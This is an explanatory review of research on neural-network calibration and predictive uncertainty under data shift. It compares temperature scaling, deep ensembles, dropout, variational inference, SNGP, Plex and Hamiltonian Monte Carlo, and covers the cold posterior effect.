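By 2019, developers could get a predictive distribution from a network in several ways, from an ordinary softmax to distributions over every weight, but they had little evidence about which would stay calibrated when the data changed. Ovadia and colleagues at Google and DeepMind ran what was, to their knowledge, the first large comparison on changed data. The group included Joshua Dillon of the TensorFlow Probability team and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, whose 2017 paper with two co-authors had made the case for deep ensembles. Deep ensembles did best in most of the tests, and every method's probabilities got worse as the changes grew. Lakshminarayanan had a stake in that result, but the group published its code and all the models' predictions so that others could check it.

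### The seven methods

The baseline was an ordinary classifier with a plain softmax.

Temperature scaling corrects the classifier's confidence after training. Guo and colleagues proposed it in 2017 as a remedy for the overconfidence they had found. It divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

The network with logits of 4, 2 and 1 for pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle had a confidence of 0.84. With a temperature of $T = 2$, the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. A temperature below 1 would raise the confidence. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. To choose $T$, a developer takes labelled examples that the network did not train on and finds the value that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on them. This takes a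 fraction of a second.

Guo and colleagues found expected calibration errors (ECE) of 4% to 10% in most of the networks they tested, and temperature scaling removed most of the error on images. The table shows some of their results. ImageNet contains about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.5% | 1.3% |
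| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Newsgroup messages | Deep averaging network | 8.0% | 4.1% |

More flexible corrections did no better. Matrix scaling lets each class's logit affect every other class. For CIFAR-100 this requires fitting 10,100 parameters to 5,000 held-out images, and it raised the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%. When Guo and colleagues gave each class its own scaling factor, the fitted factors were nearly the same. The networks were evidently similarly overconfident for every class, which is why one number could correct them. But Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out and test examples came from the same distribution.

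Monte Carlo dropout, Kendall and Gal's method, runs a network many times with different random parts switched off and averages the probabilities from all the runs to make a prediction. Ovadia and colleagues used 128 runs for each photograph.

The deep ensembles in the test had ten networks each. The members of an ensemble usually agree on familiar inputs and disagree more on unfamiliar ones. For example, if five networks tell cats from dogs, and three give "cat" a probability of 0.95 for a blurred photograph while two give it 0.05, the average is only 0.59.

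The other three methods were variational inference on the weights of all layers, variational inference on the last layer only, and dropout on the last layer only. The last-layer methods need little extra computation because most of the network runs only once.

### How the data changed

Ovadia and colleagues used six kinds of data. They first took the handwritten digits of MNIST and rotated them or shifted them sideways by increasing amounts. They then trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, and tested both on distorted photographs. They applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each, which produced 80 corrupted versions of each test set.

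For text, the researchers trained a network to sort messages from ten online newsgroups, then gave it messages from ten other newsgroups and sentences from an unrelated collection. The advertising data were 37 million records from a contest, run by the company Criteo, to predict whether someone would click on an ad. Each record had 13 numbers and 26 categories. The researchers replaced categories with random ones at increasing rates, which roughly imitates an online service where categories appear and disappear over time. They also trained a network to recognise ten classes of bacteria from pieces of their genomes and tested it on those ten and 60 others.

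Blurring or otherwise corrupting a photograph doesn't change its correct label, so calibration can be measured in the usual way. But a genome from an unknown class of bacteria has no correct label among the ten the model can choose from. For such inputs, Ovadia and colleagues checked whether the model's confidence fell. They also measured how often confident answers were right in a mixture of known and unknown classes.

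The researchers tuned each method's settings on held-out data, except on ImageNet. These held-out examples were uncorrupted, so the tuning could not prepare any method for the corruptions. A developer who doesn't know how the data will change can likewise tune only on unchanged data.

### Results on corrupted photographs

The table gives the ECE for the median corrupted version and for the 75th percentile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded:

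| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Dropout, last layer | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
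| Variational inference, last layer | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

On the median corrupted version of CIFAR-10, temperature scaling removed more than half of the plain network's calibration error and came close to the ensemble. The gap was wider on the worse corruptions. At the 75th percentile, the temperature-scaled network's confidence was off by an average of 18 percentage points, compared with 11 for the ensemble.

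The ensemble's lead was larger on ImageNet. Its 75th-percentile ECE (0.053) was slightly below the plain network's 25th-percentile ECE (0.057), so the ensemble was about as well calibrated on bad corruptions as the plain network was on mild ones.

The ensemble also had the best Brier scores. On the median corrupted version of CIFAR-10 it scored 0.299, compared with 0.349 for dropout, 0.392 for temperature scaling and 0.425 for the plain network. (The tables evidently omit the formula's division by the number of classes, since these figures are too large to include it.) On ImageNet, dropout had less than half the plain network's ECE but a worse Brier score, 0.754 against 0.733. Its confidence matched its accuracy better, but its predictions were probably less accurate or separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Someone who looked only at ECE would have picked dropout and missed this.

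Ovadia and colleagues reported no ImageNet results for variational inference because they had difficulty getting it to work on larger datasets. Even for CIFAR-10, they could give only some of the layers random weights, and they had to remove a standard component of the ResNet and tune the starting values carefully. On MNIST, variational inference did better than every other method on heavily shifted digits, despite having the lowest accuracy on normal ones. A researcher who tested only on MNIST, as many do because it is small, would have recommended the wrong method for photographs.

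One result favoured temperature scaling. When the researchers showed the CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, the temperature-scaled network gave the least certain predictions.

### Text, advertisements and bacteria

On text, only ensembles were consistently less certain about messages from the ten unfamiliar newsgroups than about messages from the familiar ones. Both last-layer methods did worse than the plain network and made more confident mistakes, especially on the unrelated sentences.

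On the advertising data, temperature scaling did harm. Ovadia and colleagues reported these figures for the median level of change:

| Method | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.097 | 0.385 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.113 | 0.391 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.100 | 0.366 |
| Dropout | 0.085 | 0.373 |
| Variational inference | 0.254 | 0.512 |

About a quarter of the records ended in a click. A forecast that always gave that rate would have a Brier score of about 0.38 on this scale. The plain and temperature-scaled networks did slightly worse, while dropout and the ensemble did only slightly better. The ensemble had no advantage in ECE, and its Brier score was worse than dropout's once random values had replaced more than 60% of the categories.

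Variational inference got the same scores at every quartile. A model that gave every ad a near-zero chance of a click would get almost exactly those scores, so the training had probably failed, though the software would still have returned a probability for each ad.

The test on bacteria was the hardest. The networks were right about 80% of the time on the ten classes they were trained on. When the data also included bacteria from classes absent from training, the ensemble again did best, but fewer than 65% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more were correct.

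Except for the newsgroups and the bacteria, these changes were artificial, and real ones may behave differently. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (Lakara, Seth and colleagues, 2021) compared one temperature-forecasting model with an ensemble of ten in a small test on weather data with real shifts. The researchers divided the gap between the actual and the stated size of the errors by the stated size. The average was 3.55 for the single model and 1.08 for the ensemble. Averaging helped a lot, but the ensemble's errors were still about twice as large as predicted. The models were decision trees rather than neural networks, so this is stronger evidence for averaging in general than for deep ensembles.

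### Why an old temperature fails on new data

Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every input. It works when the network is overconfident by the same factor on new data as on the held-out data. Corrupting the inputs usually breaks this condition, because accuracy falls faster than the gaps between the logits do.

Take a classifier with two classes and, for simplicity, the same gap between its logits on every image of a kind. The numbers here are invented:

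| | Clear images | Foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the logits | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Original confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Confidence with $T = 1.56$ | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Temperature that would match the accuracy | 1.56 | 4.25 |

A developer who had only clear images would choose a temperature of 1.56, which would calibrate the model perfectly on those images. In fog, this correction reduces the overconfidence from 27 percentage points to 21. Removing the rest would require a temperature of 4.25, which the developer could not determine from the clear images. The developer could fit a new temperature on labelled images of fog, but in a working system those labels often arrive long after the fog, or never.

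An ensemble's correction, by contrast, depends on the input. If its members learned different features of clear images, fog will affect them differently and they will disagree, which lowers the average confidence on the foggy images only. This fails when all the members make the same mistake, as they may when they share training data and design. That probably happened with the bacteria data.

The same reasoning may explain the advertising data. If the plain network was slightly underconfident on ordinary records, the best temperature would have been below 1, which raises confidence. On changed records, where the network was already too confident, this correction would have made it more overconfident.

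### The cost of an ensemble, and a cheaper alternative

An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the storage of one network and ten times the computation to train and run. Dropout needs no extra storage but has to run the network once per sample. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles kept improving as they grew to 50 networks, but that five networks gave most of the benefit. Using more than about five samples also added little for dropout and variational inference.

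Even five passes may be too many for a car. At the 150 milliseconds per pass that Kendall and Gal measured, five passes in a row take 0.75 seconds. The car in Tempe travelled 15 metres in that time. Running the passes at once on five processors would avoid the delay, but the car would have to carry and power them.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, tried to get similar results from one network in one pass. They started from a weakness of the ordinary softmax, whose confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundaries between classes rather than from the training data. An input unlike anything in training can therefore get a confidence near 1 if it lies far from every boundary.

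They also worked out what a network ought to do with such an input. If nothing is known about the correct answers outside the training data, the forecast with the best worst-case Brier score is

$$p(y \mid x) = P(\text{familiar})\; p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) + P(\text{unfamiliar})\;\frac{1}{K}.$$

This is the network's own prediction when the input is certainly familiar, and the same probability for all $K$ classes when it is certainly unfamiliar. If the network with three classes gives "pedestrian" 0.84 but the image has an even chance of being familiar, the confidence should be $0.5 \times 0.84 + 0.5 \times 0.33$, or about 0.59. To use this, a network needs a measure of how far an input is from its training data.

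Their method, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), makes two changes to a network. It replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. With a single noise-free training example, the variance is

$$1 - e^{-d^2},$$

where $d$ is the distance from that example, as measured in the network's internal representation. It is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3.

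This is useful only if inputs that differ in reality also differ in the representation. A network could map a fallen tree and a pedestrian to nearly the same point, and the last layer would then give the tree the low uncertainty of a familiar input. SNGP therefore also limits how much each block of layers can stretch or shrink distances. Each block adds a term to its input. If that term differs between two inputs by at most $\alpha$ times the distance between them, with $\alpha < 1$, then $n$ blocks multiply the distance by at least $(1-\alpha)^n$ and at most $(1+\alpha)^n$.

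This guarantee is loose, since with $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten blocks, a distance could end up anywhere between a thousandth and 58 times its original size. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer version of the work, notes that preserving distances strictly is impossible in practice and probably undesirable, because a classifier has to discard some information and too tight a limit makes it less accurate. Developers therefore need to test whether each SNGP network recognises unfamiliar inputs.

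Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and requests to a chatbot, some of which were outside its scope. They reported that SNGP was competitive with deep ensembles in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs, and ran at about the speed of a single network. Ovadia and colleagues had also tried a Gaussian process as the last layer on CIFAR-10, but it did no better than their other last-layer methods. They fitted it differently from Liu and colleagues and did not limit how much the earlier layers distorted distances, and either difference could explain why SNGP did better.

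### Several small networks or one large one

Ten networks have ten times as many weights as one, so the ensemble's advantage might have come from its size alone. Ovadia and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by doubling the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks. Under medium and strong corruption, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals, so the researchers concluded that size did not explain the ensemble's advantage.

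Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, came to a different conclusion. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one larger network, a WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected in the same way. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, and the correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

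The group then looked at many more models, including 137 trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet. For single networks, the score on ordinary images largely predicts the score on changed ones. Ensembles follow the same trend in accuracy, NLL and Brier score. An ensemble does better than its members on changed data, but no better than expected for a single network that is equally good on ordinary data.

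The disagreement with the 2019 check is smaller than it seems. Abe and colleagues chose a single network that already matched the ensemble on ordinary images, whereas Ovadia and colleagues enlarged a network in one way and found that this did not help under corruption. Both results can hold if only some ways of enlarging a network improve it. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always easy, and they still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve a model. An ensemble is a dependable option for a developer with enough computing power, but there is no reason to think it provides a kind of protection that a better single network can't.

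They also examined the disagreement within an ensemble, which many researchers use as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. With the Brier score, the benefit of averaging is exactly the variance of the members' predictions:

$$\text{average score of the members} - \text{score of the ensemble} = \text{variance}$$

In the example with the blurred cat, the five networks have an average Brier score of 0.725, the ensemble scores 0.336, and the variance is the difference, 0.389. (These figures add up the squared errors for both classes.) Disagreement among the networks therefore measures how much averaging their predictions improves the Brier score.

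Abe and colleagues found that when the individual networks were equally unsure, they disagreed about as much on unfamiliar data as on familiar data. This suggests that disagreement does not separately detect unfamiliar data. Disagreement did rise on changed images, but only about as much as expected from the rise in each network's own uncertainty. This fits the high correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found between "aleatoric" and "epistemic" estimates.

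Researchers also dispute whether ensembles average over a Bayesian posterior. Abe and colleagues argue that an ensemble's members should not count as true posterior samples, based on the evidence about how they disagree. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that ensembles do average exactly over a posterior, provided that the prior is also estimated from the data. The dispute matters for theory but doesn't change the measured scores.

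### Newer network designs

All the photograph tests in 2019 used ResNets, which are convolutional networks, meaning they look for patterns by applying the same small filters across the whole image. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families to see whether networks still became less well calibrated as they became more accurate, as Guo and colleagues had found. The classifiers included vision transformers, which apply the design of language models to patches of an image, and MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions.

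This trend had mostly disappeared in the newer families. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer were among the most accurate and best calibrated models on ImageNet. They also lost calibration more slowly than the other families when Minderer and colleagues corrupted the images. Within most families, larger models had a slightly higher ECE than small ones on ordinary images but were usually better calibrated on strongly corrupted images.

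The amount of training data did not explain these differences. BiT, a family of ResNets, is pretrained on a large general collection of images and then trained on ImageNet. Minderer and colleagues compared versions pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. For one model size, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. They suspect that the network's design matters more, but they didn't isolate which part.

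They also compared two BiT models to see how much calibration matters relative to accuracy when a system can hand a case to a doctor at a fixed cost. The larger model's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, while the smaller model's ECE was 0.009 lower. The larger model had the lower total cost as long as the system handed over no more than 70% of cases. The accuracy gap was about nine times the calibration gap, so accuracy was likely to matter more here. Calibration could easily matter more on heavily changed data, where the 2019 networks' confidence was off by 10 to 30 percentage points.

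The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that the literature has reached no agreement on whether recent models are calibrated. Minderer and colleagues found that CLIP, a model that learned from images and text and can classify photographs without training on their labels, was well calibrated for its accuracy. A later study by LeVine and colleagues, cited in the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), found CLIP miscalibrated when used this way.

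Some of the conflict may come from ECE itself. Minderer and colleagues showed that the number of bins determined whether their more accurate BiT models had a higher or lower ECE than the less accurate ones. More bins add noise, which inflates the ECE of less accurate models the most. The study's main conclusions held with the Brier score and NLL, which need no bins.

### Which of the 2019 conclusions have survived

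Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), including several people from the 2019 team, reported the broadest later test in *Plex*. They took large models already trained on up to four billion images or hundreds of gigabytes of text, adapted them to particular tasks and measured them on 40 datasets. Their largest models had close to a billion parameters.

Plex combines a form of ensemble called BatchEnsemble with a different last layer. The members of a BatchEnsemble share most of their weights, and each has its own small set of numbers that rescale the shared weights. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million shared weights but only about 2,000 more per member. The last layer is either a Gaussian process like the one in SNGP or a layer that models noise in the labels.

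On images like those in training, nearly all the models had an ECE below 2.5%, and Plex roughly halved it. On changed images the ECE was higher, and Plex lowered it by roughly 3%. Calibration therefore still gets worse on changed data, as Minderer and colleagues also found, although newer models start out better calibrated and worsen more slowly.

The case for full deep ensembles has weakened. In tests by Tran and colleagues, a single large image model tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller models that took about as much computation to run. On two of the three language tasks, Plex with a Gaussian process layer did better than a deep ensemble that needed much more computation. On the third, detecting toxic comments, Monte Carlo dropout did best. Averaging still helped in nearly every comparison, but a developer can now get much of the benefit with less computation, or use the computation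 for a larger model.

The poor results for last-layer methods in 2019 now seem specific to last-layer dropout and last-layer variational inference. The layers in Plex improved the models even when Tran and colleagues added them only during the final adaptation to a task. This may be partly because the earlier layers had already learned much more from large datasets.

Studies disagree about whether good calibration on ordinary data predicts good calibration on changed data. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that it usually doesn't. Minderer and colleagues found that it does across network designs, and that the best designs on ImageNet stayed the best on several changed datasets. But Abe and colleagues found little correlation between a single model's ECE on ordinary data and on changed data. In *Plex*, a model's general quality predicted calibration less well than it predicted any other measure.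 Better pretraining went with better results on most tasks, but much less reliably with better calibration. A developer would therefore be unwise to treat a low ECE on a standard test set as evidence that a model is safe to use on other data.

Shifted data also affect large pretrained models. Tran and colleagues got weaker results on aerial images of land and microscope images of bowel cancer tissue, which differ from the everyday photographs used in pretraining. The size of the task's own dataset had no clear effect. A hospital that adapts a general image model may therefore be working with shifted data from the start.

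Temperature scaling is still common, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends it as the simplest and most effective correction after training. That advice is sound for data like the held-out set, and the correction takes almost no computation. But none of the later studies found a way for a temperature fitted on clear images to account for fog. Before relying on a fitted temperature, a developer should test the corrected network on labelled examples of the changes it is likely to meet, using a proper score as well as ECE.

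## The 2021 experiment that computed a nearly exact Bayesian answer

Variational inference did poorly in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, who could not get it to work on ImageNet at all. The cause may be the approximation, since independent normal distributions may describe the posterior over a network's weights badly. Or it may be the Bayesian model itself, in which case even the exact posterior would predict badly. Telling these apart requires a nearly exact posterior. In 2021, researchers at New York University and Google computed one for a small image classifier, using 512 of Google's specialised processors.

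### Cold posteriors

*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) had made the second explanation look likely. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues sampled from the posterior by adding carefully scaled random noise to each training step. The noise keeps the weights moving among plausible values, and saving them at intervals gives a set of networks whose predictions can be averaged. For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the averaged predictions were 88.2% accurate, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained in the ordinary way.

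Wenzel and colleagues then sharpened the posterior with a temperature $T$:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl(P(D \mid w)\,P(w)\bigr)^{1/T}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the posterior from Bayes' rule. A "cold" posterior has $T$ below 1 and concentrates on the most probable weights, and as $T$ approaches 0 only the single best setting remains. In the earlier example with one weight, the exact posterior had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. At $T = 0.1$ the mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is 0.22. (Temperature scaling is a different operation, since it leaves the weights alone.)

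Cooling clearly improved both accuracy and negative log-likelihood (NLL) on CIFAR-10 at temperatures below 0.1. Even at 0.0001, the average did better than it had at $T = 1$ and better than the single network. The Brier score and the expected calibration error (ECE) improved too. On IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

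This shouldn't happen if the prior and the likelihood are both correct, because the posterior at $T = 1$ then gives the best predictions on average. A temperature of 0.1 amounts to counting every training example ten times, which overstates the evidence.

Wenzel and colleagues found that other researchers had done something similar for years, often without drawing attention to it. Several had multiplied the KL penalty in variational inference by a factor below 1, in one case as small as 0.00001, which cools the likelihood part of the posterior. (The unscaled penalty in the TensorFlow tutorial was the opposite error, making the posterior far too hot.) In one paper, the cooling came from a programming mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning had performed well at $T = 1$.

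They first suspected that their sampler caused the effect. But the sampler agreed with a more exact method on tiny networks and artificial data, and the effect persisted at every batch size and when they extrapolated to infinitely many samples. They then drew random networks from the prior, a standard normal distribution for each weight, and ran them on the CIFAR-10 photographs. A typical network put nearly all of the photographs in the same few classes. This prior poorly describes what anyone believes before seeing the data, but changing its variance did not remove the effect.

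Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, blamed the likelihood instead. The people who assembled CIFAR-10 and ImageNet left out ambiguous pictures. Suppose three people label each picture as a cat or a dog, and it enters the dataset only if all three agree. A picture gets in 86% of the time if each person would call it a cat with probability 0.95, but only 25% of the time if that probability is 0.5. If each person says "cat" with probability $p$, all three say it with probability $p^3$. Each label in the dataset therefore carries the evidence of three, which corresponds to a temperature of about 1/3.

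Aitchison tested this on CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. Training on one label per image produced a strong cold posterior effect, and training on all the labels almost eliminated it. In a second test, on photographs of galaxies, the effect was much stronger for the images labellers agreed on most than for a random selection. The random selection still showed the effect, so curation was probably not the only cause.

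### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape. The height of the landscape is

$$U(w) = -\log P(D \mid w) - \log P(w),$$

so plausible weights lie in the valleys. Each round has four steps:

1. Give every weight a random momentum $m$, drawn from a standard normal distribution.
2. Let the ball roll for many small steps of size $\Delta$. In each one, change the momentum by $-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w)$, move the weights by $\Delta m$, and change the momentum by $-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w)$ again at the new position.
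3. Compare the total energy, $H = U(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m \rVert^2$, at the start and the end. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$, and otherwise keep the old ones.
4. Record the weights and start again with a new random momentum.

In the example with one weight, the slope of $U$ is $2w - 2$. Suppose the weight starts at 0 with a momentum of 1, and $\Delta$ is 0.5. The first half-step raises the momentum to 1.5, the weight moves to 0.75, and the second half-step raises the momentum to 1.625. The energy falls from 2.50 to 2.38, so the method would accept this move. A perfectly smooth roll would leave the energy unchanged, and the difference of 0.12 is the error from taking a large step. If the energy had risen by 0.1 instead, the method would have accepted the move with 90% probability.

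The third step corrects for these errors, so a long enough run visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. The sampler that Wenzel and colleagues used for their large networks omits this correction and estimates the slope from small batches of data. HMC computes the slope on the whole training set at every small step, which is why hardly anyone had run it on a modern network.

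### Sixty million passes through the data

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on the two kinds of network that Wenzel and colleagues had studied. A 20-layer ResNet classified photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a text network classified IMDB reviews.

To make the posterior well defined, they replaced batch normalisation, a standard component that makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch. For the same reason, they left out data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly flipping and cropping the training images. They trained on 40,960 of the 50,000 photographs because that number divides evenly among 512 processors.

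For CIFAR-10, each round of HMC took 70,248 small steps and about an hour. The group ran three independent chains of 290 rounds and discarded the first 50 rounds of each, which left 720 sets of weights. The three chains took about 61 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for an ordinary network.

The result is still only nearly exact. A standard check takes the ratio of the spread of values across different chains to the spread within each chain, which is close to 1 if the chains have explored the same region. For the predicted probabilities, the ratio was below 1.1 in 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, but for some individual weights it was very large. The chains had therefore found different weights that mostly made the same predictions, which are what matter here. Such checks cannot rule out that every chain missed an important region.

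The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. The third column shows how often each method chose the same class as HMC, and the last column shows its average accuracy on photographs with the 16 types of corruption that Ovadia and colleagues used.

| Method | Accuracy | Same answer as HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% (one chain against the other two) | 70.9% |
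| Noisy training (SGLD) | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |

SGLD, or stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, is a simple version of the noisy training that Wenzel and colleagues used.

On ordinary images, poor approximation reduced the accuracy of variational inference to about three percentage points below that of the posterior it was supposed to approximate. Deep ensembles, which many researchers regard as an alternative to Bayesian methods, came closer to HMC than variational inference did, in both accuracy and individual predictions.

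HMC also had the best likelihood on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB. Its ECE was similar to that of the other averaging methods, and the single network had the worst ECE. The individual networks that HMC sampled were often overconfident. For some test images, the probability that a chain gave the correct class swung between nearly 0 and nearly 1. The average was much better calibrated than the individual networks.

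These comparisons leave out the strongest ordinary network, Wenzel and colleagues' single ResNet, which reached 92.2% with data augmentation and all 50,000 images. HMC scored lower, without augmentation and with fewer images. The two networks also differed in other details, but a developer who only wanted accuracy on CIFAR-10 would have done better to train an ordinary network on flipped and cropped images than to run HMC's 61 million passes through the data.

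Izmailov and colleagues also tested whether confidence could separate familiar from unfamiliar images. They measured the chance that a random CIFAR-10 image would get a higher confidence than a random image from another collection:

| Unfamiliar images | HMC | Deep ensemble | Mahalanobis (a specialised detector) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.882 |
| House numbers | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.991 |

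HMC was slightly better than the ensemble, but the specialised detector was far better on house numbers. If a system only needs to recognise inputs that look nothing like its training data, an accurate posterior evidently takes a lot of computation and works fairly poorly.

### What causes the cold posterior effect

On IMDB, Izmailov and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.03 to 10 and got the best accuracy and likelihood at $T = 1$. For CIFAR-10 they reran Wenzel and colleagues' own code with and without data augmentation:

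| | Accuracy, $T = 1$ | Accuracy, $T = 0.1$ | NLL, $T = 1$ | NLL, $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Without augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |

Cooling helped when the training data were augmented and hurt otherwise. This is probably because a network trained with augmentation sees many versions of each photograph, while the formula for the posterior still counts the photograph once. Lowering the temperature gives the extra versions some weight. Nobody knows exactly how much weight they should get, because ten crops of one photograph provide less information than ten different photographs.

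Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the cold posterior effect was largely an artefact of augmentation. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, found this too simple, because augmentation, artificially curated labels or a bad prior could each produce the effect alone. To test the prior, they trained on smaller and smaller random subsets of a dataset, since a prior matters more when there are fewer examples. The results linked the effect strongly to the prior. They did not find the effect in a real curated dataset, which counts against Aitchison's theory as a general explanation.

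In a chapter of *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), Zhang, Wu and colleagues prove that cooling helps only when the posterior underfits, meaning that it puts too much probability on weights that fit the data poorly. Bad priors, undercounted augmentation and unusually clear labels could each cause this, which would help explain these findings together. On this account, the temperature is a reasonable setting to tune, and a low best value suggests that the model gives its data too little weight.

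For someone building a classifier, the first row of the table matters most, because the cold posterior with augmentation was more accurate than the other three combinations. Turning off augmentation makes Bayes' rule work as it should, but lowers accuracy by about four percentage points.

### Corrupted images

Most surprisingly, HMC was no more accurate than a single ordinary network on corrupted images (last column of the CIFAR-10 table), although it was six percentage points more accurate on clean ones. The ensemble was six points more accurate than both on corrupted images. On the strongest corruptions, the single network tended to do better than the average of all 720 HMC samples. At the highest level of pixelation, HMC was right 44% of the time and the ordinary network 69%.

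The cruder approximations did better on corrupted images. Among the methods based on noisy training, the versions that matched HMC more closely on clean images tended to be less accurate on corrupted ones. Izmailov and colleagues suggested that good performance on corrupted data may be a sign that a Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly. This is awkward for the field because people had often recommended Bayesian methods for this kind of data.

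### The input that was always zero

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, worked out the cause. ("Covariate shift" means that the inputs change while the correct answer for each input stays the same.) A model with two inputs is enough to show it:

$$\text{output} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Suppose $x_2$ is zero in every training example, like a corner pixel that is always black. Then $w_2$ never affects a prediction, so the data contain no information about it. If its prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its posterior is the same.

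Suppose a fault during use makes $x_2$ equal to 3. The second term becomes $3w_2$, whose variance is $3^2 \times 1 = 9$. Each network sampled from the posterior has its own random $w_2$, so this term makes their outputs vary with a standard deviation of 3, regardless of the object in the picture. A hundred such pixels with a value of 0.3 each would have the same effect, because $100 \times 0.3^2$ is also 9.

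In ordinary training, by contrast, weight decay pulls every weight towards zero unless the training data favour another value, so $w_2$ ends up at or near 0 and the fault has little or no effect on the network's output. Each member of a deep ensemble is trained in the same way, so ensembles also avoid the problem.

The Bayesian answer is arguably the right one. Nobody knows what $x_2$ means when it isn't zero, so the model should become less certain. In this simple model, the confidence falls but the prediction stays the same. Suppose the output is the logit for "pedestrian" against "no pedestrian" and the first term is 4. The confidence is then 0.98 with $x_2 = 0$ and, averaged over the random values of $w_2$, about 0.87 with $x_2 = 3$. A car could sensibly slow down in response.

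The fault's effect doesn't average out as neatly in deep networks, because most pass each sum through a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The average of $3w_2$ is 0, but the average of $\text{ReLU}(3w_2)$ is about 1.2. The fault therefore shifts the average value that reaches the next layer, as well as adding noise to it, and can change the final answer. In an experiment on handwritten digits with strong random noise, Izmailov and colleagues found that an ordinary network was still right nearly 60% of the time, while a single network drawn by HMC was right about 20% of the time. Averaging many such networks was still less accurate than using the ordinary network.

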